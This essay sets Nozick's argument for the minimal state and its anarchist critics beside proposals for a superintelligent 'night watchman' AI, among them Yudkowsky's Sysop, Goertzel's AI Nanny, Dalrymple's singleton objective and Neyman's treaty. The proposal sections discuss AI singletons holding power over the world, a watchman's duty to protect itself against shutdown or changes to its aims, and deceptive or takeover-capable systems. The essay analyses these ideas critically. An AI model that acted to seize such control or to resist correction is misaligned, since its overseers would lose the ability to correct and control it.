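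The newcomer's price advantage is more doubtful. Suppose that protecting a client costs $100 a year, and that the dominant agency has 900 clients and also protects 100 independents for free, at a cost of $45 each. Each client then pays $105, while the newcomer can charge $100. If half the clients leave, the rest must pay $110, which will drive out more of them. But the newcomer's clients won't want to be punished by independents who judge guilt by reading tea leaves either. If the newcomer stops independents from using such methods on its clients, then by Nozick's principle it also owes them compensation. If the two firms split the bill and have 450 clients each, both charge $105, and the dominant agency's only remaining disadvantage is the cost of watching the newcomer.

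In Childs's version, the fourth step also breaks Nozick's requirement that every step be permissible, because a state that stopped paying compensation while it still restricted independents would violate their rights. Childs could repair this by having everyone restricted move to an approved firm first, which would leave nobody to compensate. His argument establishes that the dominant agency may not defend its monopoly against an honest copy, but not that the agency would lose its customers.

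### Is the agency a state, and who is left outside it?

Sanders grants Nozick every moral premise and asks whether the resulting agency meets Nozick's own definition of a state. Nozick's working condition is that a state announces that it will punish all unauthorised force. Sanders argues that the dominant agency has no right to announce this, because it has no right to punish an independent, Joe Bock, for using force on another independent. The announcement would threaten to violate rights, but without it the agency isn't a state. Nozick saw the gap and relaxed the condition. He compared the agency with what anthropologists call states, and said that he would sometimes call it only a "statelike entity".

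The agency does not protect everyone either. It owes compensation only to independents whose methods it forbids, and only in their disputes with its clients. If one independent robs another, or if a client robs an independent whose methods are perfectly reliable, the agency owes the victim nothing.

Nozick answered that a state could also stay out of a quarrel when all the parties choose to opt out, and perhaps should. Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, is also a critic, but he helps Nozick here by arguing that a state need not protect everyone to be a state. Germany in the late 1930s did not protect many of the people within its borders, and it was still a state, though an unjust one. This answers the objection about universal protection, but the lack of a monopoly is harder to excuse. An organisation that lets people settle their own quarrels by force, without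 its permission, has given up much of what anarchists object to. If nearly everyone is a client, though, few quarrels are left for outsiders to settle, so the difference is small in practice.

In Mises Wire's *Nozick and the Minimal State*, Gordon objects to Nozick's account of how a dominant agency arises. In that account, customers leave firms that lose fights and join the one that wins, which makes it stronger and attracts still more customers. Gordon asks why this process would stop before almost everybody had joined. If it doesn't stop, there is no sizeable group of independents for the agency to restrict and compensate, and the result is a very popular private firm rather than a state. If the process doesn't work at all, no agency becomes dominant, so the market doesn't produce a state in that case either.

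The best answer to Gordon's objection is that the moral argument does not need many independents, because even one stubborn tea-leaf reader raises the question of whether the agency may stop him. Compensation could also keep people outside, since Warren notes that a discount for non-members is a reason not to join. But that brings back the financial strain that Childs relied on. The objection weakens Nozick's account of how people would behave more than his account of what the agency may do.

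Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, found two other breaks of this kind. Nozick says that the agency would be morally required to protect non-clients, but an invisible-hand explanation has to show that firms would do it, and a profit-seeking business has no evident reason to. The story also does not explain why states have borders. If the agency must guard its clients against risky enforcement, distance does not seem to matter, and the reasoning leads to a single protector for the whole world. AI proposals tend to assume a protector of that scale, but Davidson took this result as a sign that Nozick had borrowed separate territories from existing states without explaining them.

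### Do competing protectors merge?

Nozick thought that rival agencies would fight until one won, divide the land between them, or agree on a common system of appeals. He counted each outcome as leaving a single dominant agency in a territory. Rothbard replied that fighting is expensive and frightens customers, so agencies would agree on arbitrators in advance, and that thousands of separate agreements do not add up to one court system. The United States then had over 23,000 professional arbitrators. Sanders added that there may be no strongest agency, since A might always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A. The boxers Ali, Foreman and Frazier had recently formed a similar cycle.

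Rothbard cited the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants, nobles and the Church ran competing courts. He also cited Ireland before Cromwell's conquest, where he said jurists and protection agencies competed for a thousand years without any becoming dominant. These cases show that rival courts can last a long time, but they are weaker evidence about competition in the use of force. Merchants at a fair depended on one another for trade, and American arbitrators work in a country whose courts enforce their decisions.

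The economist Tyler Cowen thought that the anarchists' own solution, a network of cooperating protection firms, could produce a cartel. His *Law as a Public Good* (1992) began a long exchange, and his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* restated the argument two years later. A supermarket can serve its customers during a price war with another, but a protection firm is little use to its customers if other firms ignore its decisions, so it needs good relations with them. A network that can cut off an outlaw agency for sheltering criminals can also cut off an honest one for charging too little. New entrants and cheating members usually break up cartels, but here neither could win customers. Cowen argued that firms too poorly organised to punish price-cutters would also be unable to punish outlaws.

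The economist David Friedman, who wrote *The Machinery of Freedom*, replied that outlaw agencies would lose customers without any joint action against them, and that many agencies would struggle to collude. Cowen answered that the number of bodies with the final word in disputes matters, not the number of police forces.

*Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan 1993) argues that boycotting an outlaw agency differs from boycotting a price-cutter. Each firm has its own reason to avoid a violent agency, since dealing with it may get employees killed. But a firm that refuses to deal with an honest price-cutter gives up a profitable arrangement for the benefit of the whole industry, so it will be tempted to cheat. Caplan also expected protection to be a weak network, because most crime is local and firms would earn much of their income from patrols and guarding buildings,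 which don't depend on other firms' cooperation. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) develops the distinction and supports it with case studies of networks before and after antitrust law.

In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) conceded that a cartel needs more cooperation than arbitration does, but argued that arbitration still needs a substantial amount. When clients of two agencies quarrel, each agency would most like to stand firm while the other gives way, but would rather give way than fight. There are two stable outcomes, and in each the same agency always gives way, regardless of who was in the right. To do better, the agencies need arbitrators whom both will obey, rules for choosing them, and a way to expel members who ignore them.

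An organisation that can do all this, they argue, can also keep out newcomers. In their example, a new firm called Young Guns asks to join and the members refuse. The members forbid one another to arbitrate with it, on pain of expulsion, and stop using any arbitrator who takes its cases. Young Guns must then fight over every dispute or fail its customers. A member has less reason to cheat than in an ordinary cartel, because its own customers may leave for a tougher firm if the member gives way to Young Guns.

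This is awkward for Rothbard, who held that people may refuse to deal with whomever they choose, and that breaking a voluntary boycott by force is aggression. He cannot object if established firms merely decline to arbitrate with Young Guns, only if they use force to make it back down in a dispute where its client is in the right. The cartel would need to do that sooner or later, so Cowen and Sutter's account does not save Nozick's argument either. They describe how something like a state could grow out of competing agencies, but the process violates the rights of honest competitors.

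Cowen and Sutter's evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Medieval merchant guilds formed to protect traders from princes and often went on to restrict entry. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, began with rules to limit violence in football and later enforced a cap on what players could receive, even though a rival association existed. But neither the guilds nor the NCAA sold protection. Cowen and Sutter also point out that governments now exist everywhere, but this fits equally well with Rothbard's view that states began in conquest.

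Defenders of competing protectors, such as Friedman, often cite medieval Iceland. From about 930 until the early 1260s, the island had a common law, an assembly and courts, but no king and no police. A man who won a case had to enforce the judgement himself, with help from his relatives and the chieftain he followed. A victim too weak to do so could transfer his claim to someone stronger. Farmers could leave one chieftain for another. For most of this period no single chieftain ruled the island, but by the thirteenth century a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies. These families fought a long civil war, which ended when Icelanders accepted the Norwegian king's rule.

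In Iceland, protectors competed under one body of law for some three centuries before they merged, which counts against the idea that a dominant agency must quickly emerge. Anarchists can reply that the merger happened under a law that fixed the number of chieftaincies, so a newcomer could acquire an existing one but not start a new one. The merger gives Nozick little support in any case, because the monopoly came through war and a foreign crown, not through customers choosing the best firm.

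In a review of this exchange, *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson, 2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman about outlaws and with Caplan that the network might be weak, but he still thought collusion was a serious concern and proposed private law under antitrust regulation. That may be the most sensible position on the evidence. But a regulator strong enough to break up a cartel of armed firms would itself be a protector with power over all the others, and anarchists would ask what gave it the right to that power.

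### A history that never happened

Rothbard's most general objection is that no state came about as Nozick describes. He claimed that wherever the facts are available, states began in violence and conquest, and he quoted Thomas Paine's description of the first king as "the principal ruffian of some restless gang". If a state is justified only when its origin violated no one's rights, then no existing state is justified. Rothbard concluded that Nozick ought to call for abolishing them all and wait to see whether a minimal state emerges. He also thought that even a rights-respecting origin would not justify a state, because people cannot sign away their rights over their own bodies and wills, let alone their descendants'.

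Roark thinks the historical point does not count against Nozick, who claimed only that a state *need not* violate rights in arising. Warren replies that if Nozick claimed only this, he hardly needed his long story. A state wrongs none of the adults in its territory if they all give it clear and informed consent, and most anarchists would agree. The interesting claim is that a state could be justified without everybody's consent, and even this would not settle whether any existing state is justified.

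Warren takes a more ambitious reading from the philosopher Ralf Bader, who argues that Nozick was asking what *would* have happened if nobody had violated anyone's rights. Justice requires returning a stolen car because the owner would still have it if not for the theft. In the same way, if a minimal state would have arisen without rights violations, our institutions should match it now, whatever their actual history. This answers Rothbard's charge that Nozick must first wait for anarchy, but it requires much stronger proof, because Nozick then has to show that a dominant agency would emerge, not merely that it could.

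Warren concludes that Nozick's early steps, from protection firms to a dominant agency, are possible but not shown to be likely, and that the last step, in which the agency restricts outsiders and compensates them, fails on either reading. The first conclusion is hard to reject after the dispute over cartels. The second depends on Warren's view that rights have very few exceptions. Someone who thinks the guards may hold the man at the gate while they check his evidence has already accepted another exception, and can accept some of Nozick's argument, though not all of it.

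A superintelligent protector's actual history would also include rights violations, but Bader's reading would let the protector's defenders argue that free people would have ended up under one anyway. They would have to show that people who started with their rights intact would have come under a single protector without any of them being wronged along the way. Economists disagree about whether that would happen even among ordinary security firms.

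## Proposals for a superintelligent night watchman

Nozick and his anarchist critics argued about whether a protector could gain its position without wronging anyone. Writers on AI have mostly started from the expectation that somebody may soon build a system that no person or government can resist, whether or not anyone has the right to, and they look for the least intrusive job to give it.

### The Sysop and the AI Nanny

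Before the idea had this name, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a "Sysop" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. This benevolent superintelligence would act as a single underlying operating system for the Solar System and later for all the space that humans settle. He was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in communities called polises. Egan's polises are peaceful, but Yudkowsky could not see why they would stay that way. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, most might do no harm, but one would eventually attack the others. If each had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, for example, there would be a 63% chance of at least one among the first hundred. Perfect defences would solve this problem but create a worse one, because the rulers of a polis could then torture trillions of minds and nobody outside could stop them.

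The Sysop would prevent both, and otherwise people could do what they liked with any matter they controlled. Someone who tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to argue that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". Later defenders of a night watchman rely on the same claim. He also imagined the Sysop offering everyone alive an equal share of the Solar System, which a minimal state would not do.

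Yudkowsky thought that a good enough AI, rather than its programmers, should work out from the facts whether to have a Sysop. He would have no reason to want one if someone showed that neither problem was real or that a Sysop would not help. So his case, unlike Nozick's, depends entirely on predicted results.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a weaker, temporary system. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would suppress any technology that threatened its work, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel argued that small groups can do more and more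 damage with fewer and fewer resources, that people are losing the ability to monitor them, and that nobody can stop technology from advancing.

Goertzel's nanny would do much more than Nozick's state may, including helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food and housing. He called the idea odious, like government, and thought it might be necessary for the same reasons. When he asked himself what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, he answered only "Oops." His journal article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a nanny that would hold back superhuman AI for ever.

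Goertzel assumed that a limited nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it rewrites itself. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Their objection also applies to a night watchman, because its builders would still have to make a very powerful system follow its list of duties, however short the list is.

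### Dalrymple's condition for letting everyone have an AI

Dalrymple proposed a "night watchman Singleton" in a Twitter thread in August 2022, to be in place once the most dangerous period of AI development was over. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that can put down any threat to its position. Dalrymple's would do "no more and no less" than guarantee a baseline of security to its citizens, who might include AI systems as well as people.

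Dalrymple's best argument for a night watchman is that it would leave people free to own powerful AIs. He wrote that everyone who wants their own AI can have one if and only if a night watchman is in place, because the watchman will ensure that they can't go to war. Without it, anyone who owned a powerful AI could attack everyone else, so somebody would have to decide who may own one. Much as Locke thought people would give up the private right to punish in return for impartial judges, Dalrymple's citizens would give up the power to make war in return for a technology that would otherwise be too dangerous to share.

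In February 2023 Dalrymple added that a watchman able to make credible threats of force was necessary if powerful AIs with alien minds might appear, but that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". If raiders attacked a village, his watchman would keep them out, and would also stop the villagers from burning down the raiders' homes the next day. It would have a reason to use the mildest force that works, and no reason to punish anyone except to prevent further attacks.

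### The worst-off citizen

In the same thread Dalrymple gave the watchman an objective. Its "utility function", the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is a minimum over all citizens. It covers how far anyone has violated their boundaries and how far they fall short of a baseline of access to natural resources. For citizen *i*, let *b*ᵢ be the boundary score, which is zero if nobody has violated it and negative otherwise, and let *r*ᵢ be the resource score, which is zero at the baseline and negative below it. On the most natural reading, the function is

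U = the smallest of b₁, r₁, b₂, r₂, …

The highest possible value of U is zero. Once nobody's boundary is violated and nobody is short of resources, the watchman cannot improve its score further, so it has no reason to arrange people's lives for them, whereas a machine that maximised happiness could always find something more to improve. Using a minimum also gives individuals some protection against being outweighed by large numbers of people, because no quantity of small benefits to others can make up for a severe violation of one person's boundary.

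It is still a goal, not a side constraint. Suppose raiders are on their way to X's island, and the raid would give X a score of −10. The watchman can get there in time only by taking Y's boat. Y has done nothing wrong and refuses to lend or sell it. Taking the boat would give Y a score of −2, and the watchman could then stop the raid without hurting anyone.

| Act | X's score | Y's score | Minimum |
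|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the boat alone | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Take the boat | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Taking the boat raises the minimum from −10 to −2, so the watchman must take it. A side constraint forbids this, because Y's boat is not the watchman's to use, however much X needs it. Many people would side with the watchman, and Nozick's critics would say his theory is too strict about minor impositions like this one. But the function contains no rule against the watchman's own violations. It gives a theft by the watchman the same score as a theft by the raiders, and the utilitarianism of rights also treats the two alike.

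Using the minimum score instead of the total matters when many people are in danger. If the watchman can prevent either one raid scoring −10 or a million raids on other people, each scoring −9, it must prevent the single raid. A protector that went by the total would prevent the million. Neither result looks like respect for rights, though most people would probably find the watchman's choice harder to accept.

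In the village, where raiders are about to kill ten people, the function gives the watchman no guidance. Suppose being killed scores −100. Ten villagers get that score if the watchman stays out, three if it fights, and one if it kills the innocent villager whom the raiders want. The minimum is −100 in every case, so the function ranks the three acts equally. Likewise, if there were even one murder in the world that the watchman could not prevent, nothing it did for anyone else would raise its score.

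The usual fix for this kind of rule is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. In the village, the second-lowest score is −100 if the watchman fights or stays out, and zero if it kills the innocent villager. With this tie-break, the watchman must therefore kill him, as it must under the utilitarianism of rights. A designer who wants the watchman to fight the raiders and leave the villager alone has to add a rule about what the watchman itself may do.

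The second half of the function also takes the watchman beyond Nozick's minimal state. If a citizen is short of water through nobody's fault, the watchman has a reason to take some from a neighbour. Dalrymple's baseline would apply everywhere, whereas Nozick allowed something similar only in special cases. He held, for example, that if every other waterhole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes.

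### Could a few prohibitions be enough?

Dalrymple has an answer to the boat example, though he did not write it as one. A watchman that can keep every score at zero never has to choose between Y's property and X's safety, and a superintelligence with its own fleet would not need to take anyone's boat. In December 2022 he proposed what he called the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). It has two parts:

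- There is a set of features, which humans can understand, that score any course of events over a limited period at zero or below. If they all stay close to zero, humanity will very probably be safe from extinction and comparable disasters.
- It is very probably feasible to keep them all at zero, using technology that science can reach.

He expected such a set to lie somewhere between everything that humanity would endorse after full reflection and a bare ban on killing everyone. His analogy was that someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert won't damage their ears if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Similarly, a rule about boundaries could protect people without much ethical theory. It would cover deaths from violence and pandemics, but not cancer, which develops inside a person's own boundary, so a system might have to cross that boundary to cure it.

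The first part of the hypothesis is open to counterexamples. One critic described an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops working, so that everyone starves even though the AI has not touched anyone. Dalrymple's resource baseline might cover this case, but the need for it shows that boundaries alone are not enough. In a 2024 interview, Dalrymple agreed that designers would probably have to specify a few other things separately, such as clean air and clean water.

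The second part matters more for the protector's paradox. If a score of zero can't be achieved, the watchman must again weigh one person's boundary against another's, and only a very powerful watchman could be confident of keeping everyone's score at zero. Under the hypothesis, then, the watchman must be powerful for moral as well as practical reasons.

By August 2023, Dalrymple was describing a different use of boundaries, in which people would keep a superintelligence in a box and use it only to plan limited tasks over limited periods. They would reject any plan that could not be verified against safety criteria, including a rule against violating people's natural boundaries. This proposal comes much closer to Nozick's instruction to pursue a goal only through permitted acts. But a boxed system protects people only if someone gives it that task, and a plan to stop the raid by taking Y's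 boat would then fail the check.

Chris Lakin, who collected many of Dalrymple's remarks on boundaries, supported the general idea but rejected the proposal to have an AI minimise violations. He said he would offer an alternative, and his replies to the critic of the hypothesis outline one. He treated boundaries as rules of conduct that consent and promises can modify. In his view, a surgeon who operates on a willing patient respects the patient's boundary, and an AI that promised to support people and then stopped would be stealing from them. When the critic brought up killing Hitler in 1940, Lakin wondered whether the theory might need to "minimize net boundary violations" after all. He disliked how close this came to utilitarianism and left the question open. Nozick left the same difficulty open when he set aside the question of moral catastrophes.

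Consent is also missing from Dalrymple's 2022 function. He acknowledged the problem in his 2024 interview with Lakin, pointing out that an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from cutting into a cancer patient who wanted a tumour removed. He hoped that the researcher Andrew Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", which would let people give permission for a crossing, could deal with such cases, but he could not yet see how to fill in the mathematics. He now described his aim as formalising injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. These injunctions sound much more like side constraints than the minimum did.

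### What Dalrymple thinks now

Dalrymple later became less favourable to a single protector. He has since worked for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and his LessWrong profile, under the name davidad, lists him as a former programme director there. In January 2026 he published two long conversations about how his opinions had changed.

In his *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour, David Dalrymple (known as davidad) argued that some large language models have learned what it means to be good, although they do not reliably act on it. Alfour disagreed, and said that giving a great deal of power to one such model, or to a society of them, would be terrible. Dalrymple replied that he also thought "a singleton would be bad", but that he did not expect one, because AI systems were improving themselves only gradually and a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus ran as millions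 of copies, none with much advantage over the others.

He went further in the second, tutor vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He said capable AI was spreading too widely for governments to contain, and he expected an ecosystem of superintelligent agents, some good, some deceptive and some pursuing dangerous goals. He thought the best response was to help the good ones become better and more effective. He also rejected utilitarianism and most other forms of consequentialism, and described "optimizing for single-dimensional measures of world-states" as essentially the root of all evil.

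He did not mention his 2022 function in that remark, but the function takes a minimum over all citizens, which reduces the state of the world to a single number. He has not clearly withdrawn the night watchman proposal. He called a singleton bad in a discussion about giving a model broad power, and a watchman's power would have a narrow purpose. But he no longer expects a world in which one system could do the job, and he has given up the kind of ethics that the function expressed.

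### Neyman's treaty

The AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman published a more detailed plan, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, in July 2025. He assumes that researchers have more or less solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their makers intend. He also assumes that the United States and China, perhaps with others, are racing to build superintelligence amid rising tension between them, and that the step from helpful AI to superintelligence will take only a year or two.

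He argues that a world whose AI systems obey their owners would still be dangerous. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could use it to engineer a pandemic. If only one country does, its rivals might start a nuclear war rather than let it gain permanent control over them. He therefore proposes that the leading powers agree to build one system whose only purpose is to keep the peace. They would set out its duties in a treaty, then let one another inspect its training, so that each could check that nobody had planted a secret instruction in the system.

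One commenter objected that solving alignment is a massive assumption, and that anyone who had solved it might do better to build a superintelligence that maximises human flourishing. Neyman defends the narrower system partly on political grounds, since governments that would never agree on what flourishing means might still agree that they do not want to be invaded. He compares the treaty to the United States Constitution. The states disagreed about slavery and how to divide seats in Congress, but they compromised because each needed the union. The comparison is a little unfortunate because the compromise over slavery came at the expense of people who had no part in the negotiations.

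Neyman expects the watchman to use very little force. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell the Russian government that it had seen the preparations and that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Like Dalrymple's, this watchman would protect aggressors as well as victims, and it would keep the peace mainly because everyone knew it could stop an attack. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely let other people's AI systems become more powerful.

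Neyman intends the arrangement to be temporary. He hopes that a period of enforced peace would give people time to decide, with AI advice, whether they want a world government and how to use the resources of space. The watchman would not stop countries from forming such a government if they did so without coercion. He also wants a demanding procedure for changing the watchman's duties or retiring it.

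### Duties beyond the minimal state

His list of duties is longer than "keep the peace" suggests. Some belong to any minimal state, but others involve forbidding things that violate nobody's rights.

| Duty | What the watchman would stop | Could a minimal state do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Invasions, genocide, engineered pandemics | Yes |
| Watch for threats | Nothing directly | Yes, if watching people does not itself violate their rights |
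| Protect itself | Attempts to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedure | Yes, against force or fraud |
| Prevent rivals | Comparably powerful AI systems that it has not found safe | Only as a ban on a risky activity, with compensation |
| Prevent early claims to space | Countries taking large parts of the universe | Only if a claim makes others worse off |
| Prevent lock-in | Permanent arrangements such as AI-enforced dictatorship | Yes for dictatorship, no for arrangements that people freely accept |
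| Prevent underhanded negotiation | Extortion and similar pressure | Only in some cases |

Neyman's watchman would leave individual murders and other small crimes to national police, whereas Nozick's minimal state protects each person against them. Dalrymple's function covers every citizen's boundary, so it would give the watchman a reason to act against these crimes as well as larger threats.

Neyman wants the watchman's surveillance to be as unintrusive as possible. Troop movements are easy to see, and he thinks preparations for bioterrorism are harder, but possible, to detect. A commenter suggested that an AI inspector would have an advantage over a human one because its operators could erase its memory of everything except its report on the banned subject. Another replied that people would have good reason to doubt a promise to erase it, and that once the searches existed, governments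 would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

Neyman bases the duty concerning space on a historical comparison. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other great powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way except the Earth. Neyman thinks nobody today should accept such a treaty, because the governments of 1700 could not speak for future people and had no idea what they were giving up. He would therefore have the watchman stop a country such as Singapore from buying a claim to a large part of the universe and sending probes to occupy it.

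A follower of Nozick could accept the first half of this argument. Rulers cannot pass on title to something they don't own, so other countries could ignore Singapore's purchase. But that doesn't mean anyone may turn back a probe on its way to a planet that nobody uses. Nozick, adapting Locke, thought that people may take unowned things as long as this leaves nobody else worse off. A claim to one distant planet would probably meet that condition, though a claim to a whole galaxy might not. One commenter thought the duty was unnecessary because Spain and Portugal kept renegotiating their 1494 treaty dividing up the world, and most other countries ignored it. This is only partly reassuring, since a superintelligence that reached a star first might be much harder to ignore than a Spanish claim to the Pacific.

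The duty to prevent lock-in covers some cases that violate rights and some that do not. A minimal state may stop a dictator who uses AI to hold power forever, because he continually violates his subjects' rights. But a religious community whose members all agree to bind themselves permanently violates nobody's rights, and Nozick thought a free system would even allow a man to sell himself into slavery. Neyman opposes permanent arrangements on the grounds that people who know very little about the future should not settle it. This is sensible, but it protects people's future options rather than their rights.

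Neyman illustrates underhanded negotiation with an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. On a libertarian view, publishing the drawings violates nobody's rights, so the watchman would seem to be forbidding a threat to do something that is itself allowed. But Nozick had doubts about blackmail, which he discussed as an example of an unproductive exchange. If the Americans would publish the drawings only to extract a concession, the deal gives the Muslim countries nothing they would not have had if the Americans had left them alone. Nozick's principles might therefore allow a ban on this tactic, but they would not allow a general ban on hard bargaining. A commenter pointed out that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, because each side uses whatever leverage it has.

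The same commenter accused Neyman of smuggling in duties that no major power would accept. Another argued that what countries can get in a negotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail, and at present the last resort is war. A watchman that bans war has to replace it with some other default. On Earth this could be existing borders and property, but hardly anything in space has an owner. The watchman would influence every later agreement by deciding what each party gets if it refuses to sign. Neyman hoped to leave those questions to wiser people in the future, but some of them would need an answer before the watchman was switched on.

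### Who is the aggressor?

Even the central duty, stopping aggression, needs a definition. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* noted that libertarians who want only to ban "initiating violence" run into trouble over cases such as trespassing and squatting. A squatter in an empty house has not hit anybody, and whether the owner starts the violence by dragging him out depends on who has a right to the house. The guards can't apply the rule against aggression until somebody has settled that question.

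Between states, the disputed property is often the territory itself. The commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would call this ordinary law enforcement, while the government in Taipei would call it an invasion. Both could agree that the watchman must stop all aggression and still disagree about whom it should stop.

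Neyman would ideally like the watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but he suggests that the treaty might need an explicit exception to bring China in, which he says would be sad. This compromise may be better than a nuclear war between rival powers. But the strongest signatories would then have decided whose boundaries the watchman defends, and more than twenty million people would lose its protection in a bargain made by others. A protector based on individual rights could not accept this, because in Nozick's theory boundaries belong to persons, and Taiwan's people do not lose theirs when two governments sign a treaty.

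He also considers having two watchmen, a Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and an American one overseeing everyone else. Taiwan is a problem for this proposal too, because if the American watchman moved to stop an invasion, the Chinese watchman might move to stop the American one. He does not say which should give way. Nozick's competing protection firms had the same problem whenever their clients quarrelled.

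The commenter's other examples concern violence within a state. A government may brutally oppress its people, or begin to massacre an ethnic minority that then tries to secede. Neyman wants the watchman to prevent genocide, so he already accepts that it may cross a state's borders to protect the people inside. But if an invasion violates a state's boundary and a massacre violates its people's boundaries, the watchman needs a rule for when it can protect one only by violating the other.

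One solution would be to protect only the boundaries of individuals, not those of states. Then the watchman could protect people in Taiwan and members of a persecuted minority without deciding who owns the territory. But it would also have to act against every government that jails its critics or conscripts its young men and, on Nozick's theory, against every government that taxes people to pay for schools. None of the major powers whose agreement Neyman's proposal needs would sign a treaty that exposed its own government to this.

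## Kantian and republican views: who may judge, and who checks the judge

Neyman's treaty could settle in advance what the watchman should do about Taiwan, but it could not list every future dispute over who attacked whom, so somebody will have to rule on the new ones. Nozick was mainly concerned with whose procedure is reliable enough to trust. Kant thought that one private party may not impose its judgement on another, however good the judgement is. Republican political philosophers (the name refers to ancient Rome, not the American party) think that people living under an unchecked power are unfree, however well it treats them.

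### Hindering a hindrance

Kant also gave the shortest reply to the protector's paradox. Kant, in *The Science of Right*, an English version of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), defined freedom as independence from compulsion by another's will, as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone under one law. His argument about force then runs:

1. Whoever does wrong hinders somebody's freedom.
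2. Resisting whatever hinders an effect helps to bring the effect about.
3. So force that resists a wrong serves freedom and is consistent with it.

He concluded that every right includes a warrant to compel anyone who violates it.

Suppose a guard pulls a robber off a traveller. Both the guard and the robber interfere with another person, but for Kant the two acts differ because the freedom to rob could never be part of a freedom that everyone has at once. The guard therefore takes nothing from the robber that the robber had a right to.

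In *Authority and Coercion*, Arthur Ripstein contrasts this with a view he finds in John Stuart Mill, on which coercion means setting back a person's interests in order to change his behaviour. On that view every use of force does harm that some benefit has to outweigh. Kant's standard case is a creditor who makes a debtor pay. The creditor is only getting what he is owed, not punishing the debtor or making an example of him. A protector that followed Kant could stop a robber without weighing the harm it did against the harm it prevented, as a protector that followed Mill would have to.

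This covers only force against wrongdoers. Kant denied that necessity gives anyone a right to use violence on a person who has used none. He thought a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself does wrong, although no law could sensibly punish him, because the threat of later execution won't deter someone who is about to drown. Dalrymple's 2022 function would have the watchman take Y's boat to save X. Kant would call that a wrong too, and the watchman could not claim the drowning man's excuse, because it isn't drowning.

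Kant's formula is much less help in judging the guards at the gate, because it gives the correct answer only to someone who already knows who the thief is. If the neighbour has the stolen goods, he is hindering the man's freedom, so the man may hinder that hindrance and the guards are wrong to stop him. If the neighbour is innocent, the guards are right to stop the man.

### Why an accurate judge is not enough

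Locke distrusted private judges because people favour themselves, and Nozick's agency objects to unreliable ways of deciding guilt, such as reading tea leaves. A protector that was never biased and almost never wrong would meet both objections, but not Kant's. He thought that people without a public legal order remain insecure, however well-meaning they are, because each does what seems right to himself and has no reason to defer to anyone else.

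Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, reads this as a claim about rights, not human weakness. Without public institutions, nobody has a duty to accept anyone else's acts, claims or verdicts. Even saints therefore could not acquire property that others must respect, enforce such rights except by imposing their own will, or settle a dispute about how a rule applies to a case.

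Property shows the difficulty best. Someone who fences off unowned land puts everyone else under a new duty to keep out, even while he is away, without asking them. Locke required him to leave enough for others. Ripstein objects that this makes the duty lighter but does not explain how one person's decision can create a duty for another. The philosopher A. John Simmons had argued that people constantly impose such duties, for example by buying a rare stamp that other collectors were saving for, taking over a public tennis court, or registering a patent. Ripstein answers that the collectors lose their hope of owning the stamp but gain no new duty, since they already had to leave it alone when someone else owned it, and that public tennis courts and patents exist only where there is a public authority. He concludes that fencing off land can bind others only if everyone has in principle conferred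 the power to do it. The same condition applies to a probe that claims an unused planet, and to a watchman that turns the probe back.

The argument is weaker for people's bodies. Kant thought that everyone is born with a right to freedom, so a guard who stops a murder doesn't need a legislature to establish the victim's right to their own life. A watchman that prevented only massacres would need public authority less than one that ruled on borders and claims to space.

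Ripstein also holds that a private association has only the powers that its members transfer to it. Nozick agreed, and saw it as a merit of his account that his agency needed no other powers. But the neighbour has no power to make the man at the gate accept his verdict about the robbery, so he cannot transfer that power to his guards.

Nozick came close to conceding the point when he wrote, in a passage Mack quotes, that the dominant agency claims only the right that everyone has but "alone is in a position to act solely by its own lights". Mack compares the agency with the quicker of two people who notice an abandoned $20 bill. The slower one misses out on the money, but nobody has wronged him. The comparison understates the stakes, because whoever loses the race to be final judge has to accept the winner's verdict in every later quarrel between them.

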